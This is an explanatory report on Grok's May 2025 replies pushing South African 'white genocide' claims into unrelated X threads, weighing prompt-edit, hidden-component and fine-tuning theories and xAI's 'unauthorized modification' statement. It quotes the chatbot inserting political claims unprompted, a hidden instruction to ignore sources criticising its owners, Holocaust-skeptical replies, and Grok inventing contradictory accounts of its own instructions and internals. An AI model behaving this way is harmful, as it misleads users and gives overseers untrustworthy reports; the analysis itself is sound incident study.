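# Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025 and xAI's "unauthorized modification" statement

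## What Grok posted on 14 May 2025, and the dispute it raised

On Wednesday 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began adding passages about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. People who had asked about a baseball player's salary, a photograph of a puppy or the name of a streaming service got several sentences about attacks on white farmers and the song "Kill the Boer". The replies stopped within hours, and many disappeared from the site. A day later xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's instructions.

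Grok's maker is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had recently acquired X. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to rival chatbots whose output he calls "woke", according to The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025).

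The replies of 14 May came from the @grok account on X, not from Grok's own app or website. According to PolitiFact, users tag the account in a thread, often with a question such as "is this real?", and the bot posts a public answer, usually of fewer than 450 characters. Everyone following the thread can see the answer, including people who never asked the bot anything. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than a million posts from such threads and found that people often call on the bot to settle political arguments.

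Grok's operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* gives the example of Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023 with instructions to keep its answers short and decline jokes that could hurt a group of people.

### The claims about South Africa

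"White genocide" generally refers to the belief that non-white people are exterminating white people around the world. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'* calls it a myth that neo-Nazis and white supremacists perpetuate. The South African version is that killers target white people, especially farmers, because of their race. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has repeated a claim that some of the country's politicians are "actively promoting white genocide". President Trump, whom Musk was then advising, used the word "genocide" for the treatment of Afrikaners, the white descendants of Dutch and other European colonists. The Star notes that the South African government strongly denies the allegation.

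White farmers are murdered in South Africa, and the dispute is over the motive and scale of the killings. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Unhinged Grok AI Is Rambling About "White Genocide" in Completely Unrelated Tweets* summarizes New York Times reporting that South African police data and other measures do not support the claim of genocide. One Grok reply gave about 50 farm murders a year out of more than 19,000 murders nationwide, or roughly a quarter of one percent. Another gave more than 4,000 farm murders since 1994, an average of about 130 a year, and credited the number to AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless farm murders were far more common in earlier years. Because they come from a chatbot, they document what users read that day but are not evidence about crime.

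Several replies also cited a 2025 court ruling that had called the genocide "imagined". The ruling is real, but it concerned a will. In *Gerntholtz and Others v Pieterse N.O and Others* (Allie, 2025), decided on 18 February, the Western Cape High Court considered a bequest to the Boerelegioen, a group that the judge described as white supremacist. The man who made the will had become obsessed with what he believed was an impending slaughter of white people, and he left the money to pay for training against it. The judge called that genocide "clearly imagined and not real", said it was fear-mongering to describe farm murders as its first stage, and struck down the bequest as vague and contrary to public policy. The group had filed papers but sent nobody to the hearing. The court explicitly rejected the idea of a genocide, but it did so in an inheritance case, without a trial of the evidence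 on farm attacks.

"Kill the Boer" is an old anti-apartheid song. "Boer" refers to a white farmer, and Musk and others say the song promotes killing white people, while The Star says it was a call for Black people to stand up against oppression. Grok's replies were fairly consistent about the song's legal status. According to one, the courts treated it as protected speech, and according to another, they ruled that it was not hate speech. These claims are no more authoritative than the bot's murder figures.

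The subject was in the American news that week because a first group of Afrikaners had landed near Washington as refugees on Monday 12 May, after the Trump administration had suspended most other refugee admissions. CNN's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries* and VentureBeat both put their number at 59. Musk was also posting about South Africa. He shared a post that claimed to show a road lined with white crosses, one for each white person killed, and by Wednesday his own post had 43 million views. In the top question under it, a user asked Grok for a fact check. Grok answered that the crosses honored victims of farm attacks of all races and that the killings were part of South Africa's wider crime problem, although it added that people debated the racial motives. Gizmodo, which reports the exchange, also found that the crosses stand for farmers of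 all races.

Grok had contradicted its owner on this point before. On 24 March, Musk complained that the "legacy media" never mentioned white genocide in South Africa. A user asked Grok to check the post, and it replied that no trustworthy source supported him. The same user asked again in May, and Grok again found no credible evidence. Grok tended to reject the claim when asked about it directly, but on 14 May it also started raising the subject unprompted.

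### What the replies contained

Some of the replies began by answering the question. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025) reproduces a reply to a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then wrote, "Regarding 'white genocide' in South Africa, some claim it's real". It added that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and ended by expressing skepticism toward "both narratives".

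Grok's reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for statistics on Gunnar Henderson, a shortstop for the Baltimore Orioles, followed the same pattern. The first sentence gave his wins above replacement, a single figure for a player's overall value. The second opened with "Regarding the South African context", as if someone in the thread had brought it up. The reply then covered the song, AfriForum's view of farm murders and the official data. 404 Media published it in full. CNN found a user who had asked Grok to describe another account in the style of a pirate. Grok began in pirate talk, switched to South Africa halfway through and kept up the pirate talk to the end.

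Other replies ignored the user's question. One user asked whether a post about the earnings of Max Scherzer, a Toronto Blue Jays pitcher, was accurate. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes Grok's reply, which does not mention Scherzer. The reply begins with the statement that the genocide claim is "highly debated", sets out AfriForum's case, and ends with the South African courts' description of the claim as "imagined". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got much the same paragraph when she gave Grok a photograph she had taken at a dog show and asked, "is this true?"

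Correcting Grok did not always stop it from bringing up South Africa. Under a video of a piglet with its blankets, one user tagged Grok and wrote only "analysis". Grok posted a long answer about farm attacks, land reform and fear among white communities. The user objected that the video was about a pig. Grok agreed and apologized for the mix-up, then returned to South Africa with the words "On that topic", as Dupré recounts.

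In two other replies, Grok treated South Africa as if the topic had been supplied with the question. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* quotes its reply to a user who asked where a photograph of a grassy landscape was taken. Grok said the query was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate" but discussed the debate anyway. When another user asked for context on a video of House Speaker Mike Johnson talking about a budget bill, Grok said that "the context" mentioned "Kill the Boer" and white genocide. According to Dupré, neither the video nor the user had mentioned South Africa.

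The replies kept returning to farm attacks, the song, racial motives and the courts, but they took different positions on the genocide claim. Most called it contested. The second piglet reply came down against it, concluding that "no genocide is confirmed". The landscape reply was more sympathetic, calling farm attacks "real and brutal", describing distrust of "mainstream denials" as warranted, and naming Musk among those highlighting the concerns. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok linked unrelated queries to 'white genocide'* quotes a reply that referred to "a failure to address this genocide" but expressed skepticism in the next sentence. A few replies stated that Grok had been instructed to accept the genocide as real, and at least one denied it. Press accounts that say Grok simply endorsed the conspiracy theory are therefore wrong about most of the replies on record, though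 even the cautious replies presented the claim to people who had asked about something else.

### How many replies, and from when

Nobody outside the company has published a total. NBC News reviewed several days of Grok's posts and found more than 20 on "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants*. That number is a minimum, because it includes only posts that reporters found and judged to be off topic. Plenty of answers that day were normal, and the count doesn't show what share were not. Gizmodo got the South African text under a picture of a puppy, but ordinary answers when it asked about a well-known joke post on the cost of candles and an article in Time magazine. VentureBeat quoted an investor's complaint that the subject came up in "every response", which was an exaggeration.

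The dataset that Migliarini and colleagues assembled probably cannot provide a better number, because they started from Grok replies that were still on X and worked upward through each thread. A deleted reply could not have served as a starting point, and the researchers warn that moderators may have removed the worst failures before collection. The dataset runs from March to early October 2025, and for May it includes up to 300 conversations from each six-hour block, or as many as 1,200 on 14 May. The researchers release post identifiers instead of text, so anyone using the data must fetch each post from X again. The records flag missing posts within a thread, so they might still show an unusual number of gaps on 14 May, which would be a trace of the deletions but would not show what the posts contained.

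The starting time matters because xAI later dated the change to about 3:15 AM Pacific time on the Wednesday, and an earlier off-topic reply would not fit that account. Some reports suggest an earlier start. The Daily Beast reported that the replies had been appearing "since at least yesterday" and began a day after the refugees arrived, which would be Tuesday. Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Is Acting Up* (2025) also gives Tuesday, citing NBC. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed the pattern "over the last few days", and Axios mentioned screenshots from the past few days that it could not immediately verify.

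The replies may have started earlier, but the evidence for this is a few loosely worded phrases. The Daily Beast and Newser both draw on NBC, so they may amount to one source, and a review covering several days of posts may not have found off-topic replies on every day. Neither the Daily Beast nor Axios shows a reply timestamped before 3:15 AM. CNN, Gizmodo, Thompson and 404 Media all place the episode on Wednesday.

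The earliest post on Wednesday with a known time is by Aric Toler, a visual investigations journalist at The New York Times, whom Gizmodo credits with spotting the pattern. X encodes the posting time in each post's identifier, which dates the Toler post linked by Hip-Hop Wired to 10:29 AM Pacific, a little over seven hours after the change xAI described. Grok's posts from those seven hours are largely undocumented. VentureBeat reproduces a Grok reply that cites an X post stamped 17:57 on 14 May. If that stamp is in universal time, users were already questioning Grok about its behavior by 10:57 AM Pacific.

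People also argued about who was responsible. Golbeck thought someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers normally vary a good deal and these kept making nearly identical points. Paul Graham, a technology investor, wrote that it looked like a bug from a recent patch, and that it would be very bad if those who controlled widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whom Musk was suing, replied with apparent sarcasm that xAI would surely explain itself fully and soon. One member of Grok's Discord community told VentureBeat that people had come to rely on the bot as a fact checker and could no longer tell whether an answer was true or "pushed by Elon". xAI and X did not answer reporters' questions on Wednesday, and The Star reported that they had still not responded on Thursday.

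By then the replies had stopped. 404 Media describes an afternoon outburst that calmed down a few hours after it began, but that starting point can only be when people noticed. If the change did go live at 3:15 AM, the bot may have been posting this material for most of the working day. Replies were already being deleted as the outburst ended. CNN found many of them gone by late Wednesday afternoon, and at 6:45 PM Eastern (3:45 PM Pacific) Gizmodo added a note that its own puppy reply had vanished along with many others. Gizmodo assumed that X had removed them. CNN reports that replies in which Grok had discussed its own instructions were deleted too, which left screenshots and quotations in news stories as the main public record of the day.

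## How a change of prompt could produce these replies

The model behind the @grok account starts fresh with each request. Software assembles a block of text, called the context, and the model reads it and writes a continuation, which becomes the post. The user's question is only a small part of the context, and anyone who can edit the rest can change what the bot posts without changing the model itself.

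### What the model reads before it answers

The question about HBO's name can serve only as an illustration, because xAI has not released the text that was in use on 14 May. The outline below follows the prompts that xAI published on 16 May, as copied in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site.

1. A user tags @grok in a thread and asks, "how many times has HBO changed its name?"
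2. An earlier stage of the system looks into the post and writes an analysis of it. Here that might be a few sentences on the streaming service's past names.
3. Software puts the question and the analysis into a template. The template opens by telling the model that it is Grok, replying to a user on X, and that it should be balanced and neutral. The question comes next, then the analysis under the heading "Post analysis", then a list of rules. One rule calls Grok "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream media. Another describes the analysis as a first-pass internet search whose results are not Grok's beliefs.
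4. The model reads all of this and writes its reply: twice since 2020.

Someone could add a sentence about South Africa to the opening lines or the rules, where it would accompany every question. Or they could add it to the earlier stage, so that the analysis of HBO included a passage on South Africa. They could also leave the text unchanged and either retrain the model or alter its internal activity while it runs. Outside commentators raised all four possibilities.

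### An instruction in the text

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, favored the simplest explanation. He told 404 Media that xAI was probably putting a lot of text about "white genocide" in front of whatever people sent to Grok. He argued that a subtler change to the model would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer than this one, which looked quick and haphazard.

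Developers train models to follow the instructions in their context, so an instruction about South Africa that lacks a condition such as "only if the user asks" can surface anywhere, even in a reply about HBO, where a person would normally ignore it. Foulds, Feldman and Pan report in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers got similar replies by placing a short text before the question. The text was an instruction to always regard the genocide claims as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer", and it did not mention unrelated questions. The article doesn't report how often this worked, and the result shows only that an added instruction would have been enough. Foulds and colleagues also state as fact that people with access to the prompt used it to produce propaganda, which an experiment of this kind cannot establish.

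The motive could have been narrower. UnHerd describes an online theory that a developer had noticed more and more questions about "white genocide" and added a rule to frame the topic as controversial without dismissing it. In this theory, the system then applied the rule too literally. Ordinary-looking instructions can have wide effects in this bot. After a run of antisemitic replies in July 2025, the @grok account posted a post-mortem, reproduced by Willison (2025), that partly blamed an instruction to reply "just like a human".

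An edit to a prompt also fits the timing, because it can take effect as soon as the new text goes live and stop having an effect when the old text is restored. It would explain why Grok returned to the topic after apologizing for it. The Present Age, a newsletter, quotes a reply in which Grok called it a mistake to veer off from a discussion of Max Scherzer's earnings, then continued, "Regarding white genocide in South Africa, it's a polarizing claim". A user's correction would not have removed the instruction, because the software would have supplied it again with the next request.

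### An instruction to a separate component

Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, doubted that anyone had clumsily added the instruction to Grok's own system prompt. He suggested that it had gone to a separate program that users couldn't see and that could search the web and X. In his account, this program wrote the Post Analysis, and Grok based its reply on that. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* quotes his conclusion that a user who asked for Grok's system prompt would find "nothing there".

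Fraser's evidence was several replies in which Grok mentioned a Post Analysis. The template published on 16 May supports his account of the design, since it has a slot with that name and an instruction to base the reply on the slot's contents. The slot's placeholder is called "response", which suggests that another model's answer fills it. None of this shows that the change of 14 May was made there.

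Some of the odder wording also makes sense if Grok received material on South Africa along with the question. Its reply about the House budget bill, which Futurism reproduces, mentions "the context". When another user asked, "Are we fucked?", Grok called the genocide something it was "instructed to accept as real based on provided facts", as shown in a screenshot in Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer*. These phrases suggest that the material was in the context, but they do not show which part of the context held it.

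Fraser's theory more easily explains why some answers that day were normal. An analysis written separately for each post could include South Africa in one case and omit it in the next, whereas a line in the fixed template would go out with every request. The advantage is modest, because models do not always follow instructions, so a fixed line could also have produced some normal answers. His theory has more trouble explaining replies in which Grok said it was following instructions. Thompson quotes one about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok wrote, without being asked, that it had been told to accept white genocide as real. If only the other program had received the instruction, it would not have reached Grok unless the analysis repeated it.

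### A change to the model

Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, also pointed to the system prompt, but he gave 404 Media two alternatives. The first was a fine-tuning pass that went wrong. In supervised fine-tuning, programmers train the existing model on new answers they have written, which is far cheaper than training it again from the start. They can also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. Either method can cause overfitting, in which the model applies the new pattern far too widely. A model trained on too many answers about farm attacks might bring them up in reply to a question about HBO.

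Overfitting therefore explains why the replies were off topic, and Guzdial's point about speed does not rule it out. Fine-tuning takes time, but xAI could have prepared the model out of public view, deployed it overnight and gone back to the old one the same day. Overfitting explains the content of the replies less well. If the training answers had endorsed the genocide claim, an overfitted model should have endorsed it too, and most of the replies did not. Retraining by itself also would not lead Grok to report that "the context" mentioned a song.

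Riedl's second alternative was that xAI had amplified a concept inside the model, which he said nobody does by accident. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had demonstrated this in 2024 with a version called Golden Gate Claude. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Anthropic's researchers found the internal "neurons" that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and then amplified them. Claude then brought up the bridge whatever the user asked. It recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross it.

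Golden Gate Claude undermines Guzdial's claim that a sophisticated change would affect only relevant questions. Engineers can also add or remove amplification without retraining the model, so its effects could start and stop abruptly. It raises a topic without dictating an opinion, which would fit Grok's hedged paragraphs. But Claude worked the bridge into its answers, as in the love story about a car that wanted to cross it, while Grok usually answered the question about HBO or baseball and then began a separate passage with "Regarding". That looks more like a model working through a list of things to cover. Amplification also doesn't obviously explain why Grok said it had instructions, and it takes much more work than editing a paragraph.

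### Why the replies argued with the claim

If someone told Grok to accept the genocide as real, it followed the instruction poorly. Asked to reply in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks, it concluded that crime was the big issue in South Africa, "not genocide". This reply is less of a problem for the prompt theories than it seems.

An added instruction puts a few sentences into the context and removes nothing from the model, so everything Grok had learned in training about the claim, including from the many articles that reject it, could still influence the reply. The other instructions also remained in the context. Riedl noted that models can behave unpredictably when a hidden instruction conflicts with other instructions from the platform or the user. The rules published on 16 May require balance, skepticism and open admission of uncertainty. If similar rules applied two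 days earlier, they would have conflicted with an instruction to accept a claim as true. Search results could have added news of the February court ruling. A reply that raises the claim, lists the evidence for it, cites the courts against it and expresses skepticism of everyone is a plausible compromise among these influences. Fraser's theory would explain such a reply more simply, because the final model may have received only a passage about South Africa and a request to be neutral.

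### What xAI's wording fits

In a statement on 15 May, quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed "the Grok response bot's prompt on X" and that the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". If the statement is accurate, the cause was a change to the text Grok was given, not fine-tuning or amplification.

Platformer took xAI's statement as essentially confirming that someone had changed Grok's system prompt. That is the natural reading, but the phrase "response bot" doesn't settle the disagreement between Guzdial and Fraser. It could mean the model that writes the final post or the whole system that produces it, including the program that writes the analysis, which presumably has its own prompt. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that xAI did not disclose how the model was changed.

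Outsiders also cannot check that the prompt was the only thing changed. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the probabilities the model uses to pick its words. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, answered "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

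### The instruction that Grok called "verbatim"

The most detailed account of the altered prompt comes from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, posted a screenshot of a Grok reply giving "the verbatim instruction" from its system prompt. According to this text, Grok was to accept the narrative of "white genocide" as real and to treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. It was to acknowledge the issue's complexity but "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated". The rest of the text, which Defector prints in full, called for more primary data and for skepticism toward mainstream accounts that dismiss the claims, and forbade support for violence.

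If the words "even if the query is unrelated" are genuine, whoever wrote the prompt asked for the off-topic replies, so they were not a malfunction. The passage would also explain the hedging in the replies, since it asks for complexity and skepticism as well as acceptance.

That close fit is also a reason for doubt. When Grok produced the text, people on X were already complaining that it kept raising South Africa in answer to unrelated queries, and it could have made up an instruction to match that behavior. Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have hallucinated the text, as language models often do. Fraser thought that the wording was not real and that Grok had pieced it together from the available evidence, though he believed it described what had "basically happened". Grok also told Tufekci that the prompt had been in place before the interactions of 14 May. At least that detail was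 probably a guess, because a prompt does not ordinarily include a record of its own edits.

Still, a model can repeat text from its prompt. Willison quotes xAI's position that it deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what Grok has been asked to do. In February 2025 Grok had told users of an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI then acknowledged the change. The reply about Kennedy is also some evidence of an instruction, because the user's question had not suggested one and the reply shares its key phrases with the text that Tufekci posted. But Grok could search X, where its earlier replies and other people's theories were visible, so the repetition is weaker evidence than several independent accounts would be.

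### Grok's other explanations

Reporters who asked Grok what had gone wrong got incompatible answers. In its reply to Nolan and Smith (2025), reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, Grok said that its creators had explicitly directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative and that this order had overridden its usual attention to relevance. Its reply to Straight Arrow News, reported in *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025), blamed a "misalignment" in its training data and denied that it had been pushing a narrative on purpose.

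Grok's most technical explanation appears in Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025). Grok wrote that a fine-tuning update had over-weighted the topic's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and subjects inside a model, and that xAI had fixed the fault by "rebalancing" them. In an answer quoted by The Present Age, Grok wrote that the story about instructions from xAI was "not accurate" and that a bug was the cause. CNN's report, carried by Madison365, includes another explanation, that Grok had failed to "pivot away from the incorrect topic once I introduced it". That might help explain a second off-topic reply in a thread, because the first had become part of the context, but it doesn't explain the first.

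CNBC reporters asked Grok on Wednesday whether someone had programmed it to discuss "white genocide", and Grok answered that it "appears I was instructed" to do so. According to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025), which carries the CNBC story, the answers cited posts by X users and press reports about the bot's behavior. Grok named Musk's influence as the likely source, based on his public statements. These answers drew on the same evidence everyone else had, so reporters who quoted them as a confession were partly repeating their own coverage.

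A model cannot inspect its own weights, its training runs or the company's record of who changed what. It can report on the text in its context, but when asked about anything else it produces the sort of explanation that usually follows such a question. Grok could not inspect its embeddings or observe anyone rebalancing them, although the Mediaite answer reads like an engineer's report. Its denials are no more reliable, including its answer to CNBC on Thursday morning that nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide" or similar conspiracies. The replies had stopped by then, and if an added instruction had caused them, xAI had presumably removed it from Grok's context.

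## xAI's statement of 15 May and how it was received

xAI gave its own account that evening in a post on X, which CNBC describes as the company's first public comment on the episode. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp of 4:50 AM universal time on 16 May, which was 9:50 PM on Thursday 15 May in California, so xAI had posted by then. It was already Friday in Europe, which is why The Decoder dates the statement to 16 May.

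### What xAI wrote

xAI put the change at "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on 14 May. California keeps daylight time in May, so PST was not in force, and read literally the phrase would mean 4:15 AM on local clocks. Americans often write PST for whatever time the West Coast is keeping. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) has "Pacific time", and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* converts the time to 6:15 AM Eastern, which also assumes 3:15 on the local clock. The difference matters little, because Grok's posts from early that morning are largely undocumented.

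xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It did not name the topic or mention South Africa or "white genocide" in the post. It also did not explain why people who asked about HBO got this response too. Grok's replies ranged from sympathetic to dismissive, so "specific response" describes them only loosely.

xAI also said the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", but did not identify the policies. The violation may have been a skipped step, unacceptable content, or both. The mention of values suggests that xAI objected to the content as well as the procedure.

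Later in the statement, xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Code review requires a second person to approve a change before it goes live. If the sentence is accurate, xAI had this requirement for prompts by May, and somebody had enough access to get around it. That person might have edited the live prompt directly, used an emergency override or had a senior colleague approve the change without checking it. Each of these failures would need a different remedy, and xAI did not say which had occurred.

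Less than two days after the change, xAI said it had already completed a "thorough investigation". A completed investigation would presumably have established who made the edit and what it contained, since software teams normally keep records of both, but xAI published neither. VentureBeat complained at the time that the company had given no names, specifics or technical detail, and in June Foulds and colleagues still described the specifics of the prompt as unknown. No further findings have come to light.

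xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

xAI's post, as VentureBeat reproduces it, does not mention reversing the modification, although Bloomberg reported that xAI had done so and The Decoder reported that it had restored the earlier prompt. A reversal is likely because the off-topic replies stopped, but xAI did not say when it happened, so nobody outside the company knows how long the altered prompt was live. The post also contains no apology and does not mention the deleted replies.

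### What xAI left out

xAI did not disclose who made the change, whether anyone had asked for it, what the text was or how it got past review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. CNN's reporters asked whether the person had lost their job or been suspended, and whether xAI would name them. They had no answer when they published *A ‘rogue employee’ was behind Grok’s unprompted ‘white genocide’ mentions*. All this fell well short of the "full and transparent explanation" that Sam Altman had mockingly predicted, in a post that then slid into an imitation of Grok's digressions.

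Even the claim that an employee made the change is an inference. Newsday's version of the AP report says "an employee at xAI", while a nearly identical report in TRT Afrika says "someone — the company didn't say who". Gizmodo wrote that the vagueness might be deliberate. But xAI promised to stop "xAI employees" from changing the prompt without review, which would be an unlikely response to an outside intruder.

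The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, which told a user under xAI's statement that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". NDTV (2025) prints the reply in full but also attributes the phrase to the company. Reilly and Gold's CNN story makes the same attribution, though the only source it quotes for the phrase is Grok. Foulds and colleagues repeat the attribution. Many readers therefore learned the phrase as xAI's explanation, although Grok had apparently made it up from the post it was replying to.

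Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need to find the cause of an AI incident, and they cite the Grok episode as an example of a problem caused by a system prompt. They ask for activity logs, which record the inputs and outputs of each part of a system, including its prompts, retrieved material, the model's reasoning and the time of each step. They also want change logs, the exact model version and details of any tools it used, such as a web browser. xAI supplied one approximate time and the name of the part that had changed. Logs from each part would settle the disagreement between Guzdial and Fraser about where the instruction was, because they would show whether South Africa was already in the Post Analysis when it reached Grok.

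Ezell and colleagues do not expect companies to publish all of this. Logs contain users' private data, so they recommend releasing the harmless parts and keeping the rest for investigators who request it. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the altered prompt, especially for a company that was about to publish its other prompts. Ezell and colleagues' list covers the system's design, inputs and errors, so complete answers would show what changed and how Grok reacted, but not necessarily who wanted the change. An aviation scheme they describe, by contrast, includes supervision and the wider organization among the causes of an accident.

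### The February precedent

xAI had been more forthcoming three months earlier. In February 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation on X. Some of them had turned on its "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning before the answer. According to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025), the reasoning showed an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Screenshots spread over the weekend of 22 and 23 February.

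Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the instruction on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote that xAI had reverted the prompt as soon as people pointed out the problem and that "Elon was not involved at any point". He thought the system was working as it should and was glad that xAI kept its prompts open.

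In May xAI disclosed none of what the public had learned in February: the text of the instruction, something about the person who added it, the supposed motive, and xAI's position on Musk's role. xAI noticeably did not repeat its denial about Musk, but this proves little, since companies leave things out of statements for many reasons.

If Babuschkin's account is right and an employee could change the prompt without asking anyone, xAI in February either had no review rule for prompts or did not enforce it. By May it had an "existing" review process, which failed. Both times, users noticed the problem before the company announced anything. The system that Babuschkin said was working depended on outsiders reading the instructions and complaining, and in May they had to infer the instructions from the bot's behavior. The February instruction is much better documented than the one Grok gave Tufekci,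 because a named executive confirmed it.

### The replies about the Holocaust

On the Thursday of the statement, a user posted a photograph of Adolf Hitler and asked Grok how many Jews he had killed. In the reply, which Musk Watch quotes, Grok attributed the figure of around 6 million to records "often cited by mainstream sources", then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned genocide. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025) notes that the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as Holocaust denial. Futurism (2025) adds that primary evidence is plentiful, because the Nazis kept meticulous records and Germany has preserved them.

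The next day, another user asked Grok why it was skeptical. Its answer, quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025), was that an unauthorized change on 14 May had made it "question mainstream narratives". Futurism reproduces two less apologetic answers. One described the reply as "nuanced, not skeptical", and the other attributed it to a programming error but maintained that academics still debated the exact figures.

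xAI did not confirm the connection. The Decoder reported on 19 May that the company had not clarified whether the two were linked. Two days later it suggested that the Holocaust reply might be a side effect, since the text Grok had given Tufekci called for skepticism toward mainstream narratives. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* does report that the company attributed the reply to the earlier change, but it quotes no statement and may have taken Grok's explanation for xAI's. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial*, an entry in an incident database, treats both sets of replies as one malfunction, in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated.

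The dates are a problem for this explanation. The off-topic replies had stopped on Wednesday, which suggests that xAI had already removed the altered text before the Holocaust reply on Thursday. Some of the text may have stayed in the system longer. But the Holocaust reply also echoes the rule about extreme skepticism in the ordinary Grok prompt that xAI published. If that prompt caused the reply, the fault lay in instructions that xAI had approved. Musk Watch raises another possibility, that Grok was repeating what users had posted on X.

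The Independent asked Grok the same question on Sunday, and Grok answered six million, citing "extensive historical evidence". If xAI had not edited the ordinary prompt in the meantime, this is evidence that the prompt was not the cause, but it is weak evidence because a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one request to the next.

### Suspicion of Musk

Much of the press suspected Musk, and Gizmodo made the most detailed case. He had promoted the genocide claim for years. The day before the replies, he shared the post about white crosses, and Grok contradicted it in front of his followers. The time of the change, 3:15 AM in California, did not rule him out, because he was traveling in the Middle East with President Trump, and it was 1:15 PM in Qatar. Gizmodo also recalled that in 2023, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew 29 million views and Musk's drew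 9 million, Musk flew to San Francisco to demand changes to the site's algorithm. Users soon saw far more of his posts.

This evidence is circumstantial. It shows that Musk had a motive and had interfered with his products before, but nothing in it connects him to the edit, and Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Grok had contradicted Musk on the same subject in March and no similar outburst followed. Gizmodo offered an alternative explanation, that employees had seen Grok fact-checking Musk and changed it to favor him.

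The coverage includes no comment from Musk about the episode. He had not responded when Platformer went to press, though he had posted several more times about discrimination and violence against white South Africans. Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher, also found that he had not acknowledged it and was posting about South African politics and his new character in the video game Diablo. Musk Watch's roundup of his interviews the following week does not mention it either, but the roundup is selective.

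### The case for a blunder

Others thought that someone had made a limited change and botched it. Paul Graham guessed that the cause was a buggy patch, though he hoped he was wrong. UnHerd published a theory that Grok was following a rule about the topic too literally. Golbeck told the AP that whoever hard-coded the answer had made a mistake, so it came up far more often than intended. Riedl told 404 Media that if a system prompt was responsible, xAI had not tested it sufficiently.

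Tufekci looked for the mistake in the text Grok had given her, which begins "When responding to queries". According to The Independent, she thought whoever wrote it wanted a narrow answer to questions about racial violence but "messed up the first four words", and so applied it to every question. The later phrase "even if the query is unrelated" is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

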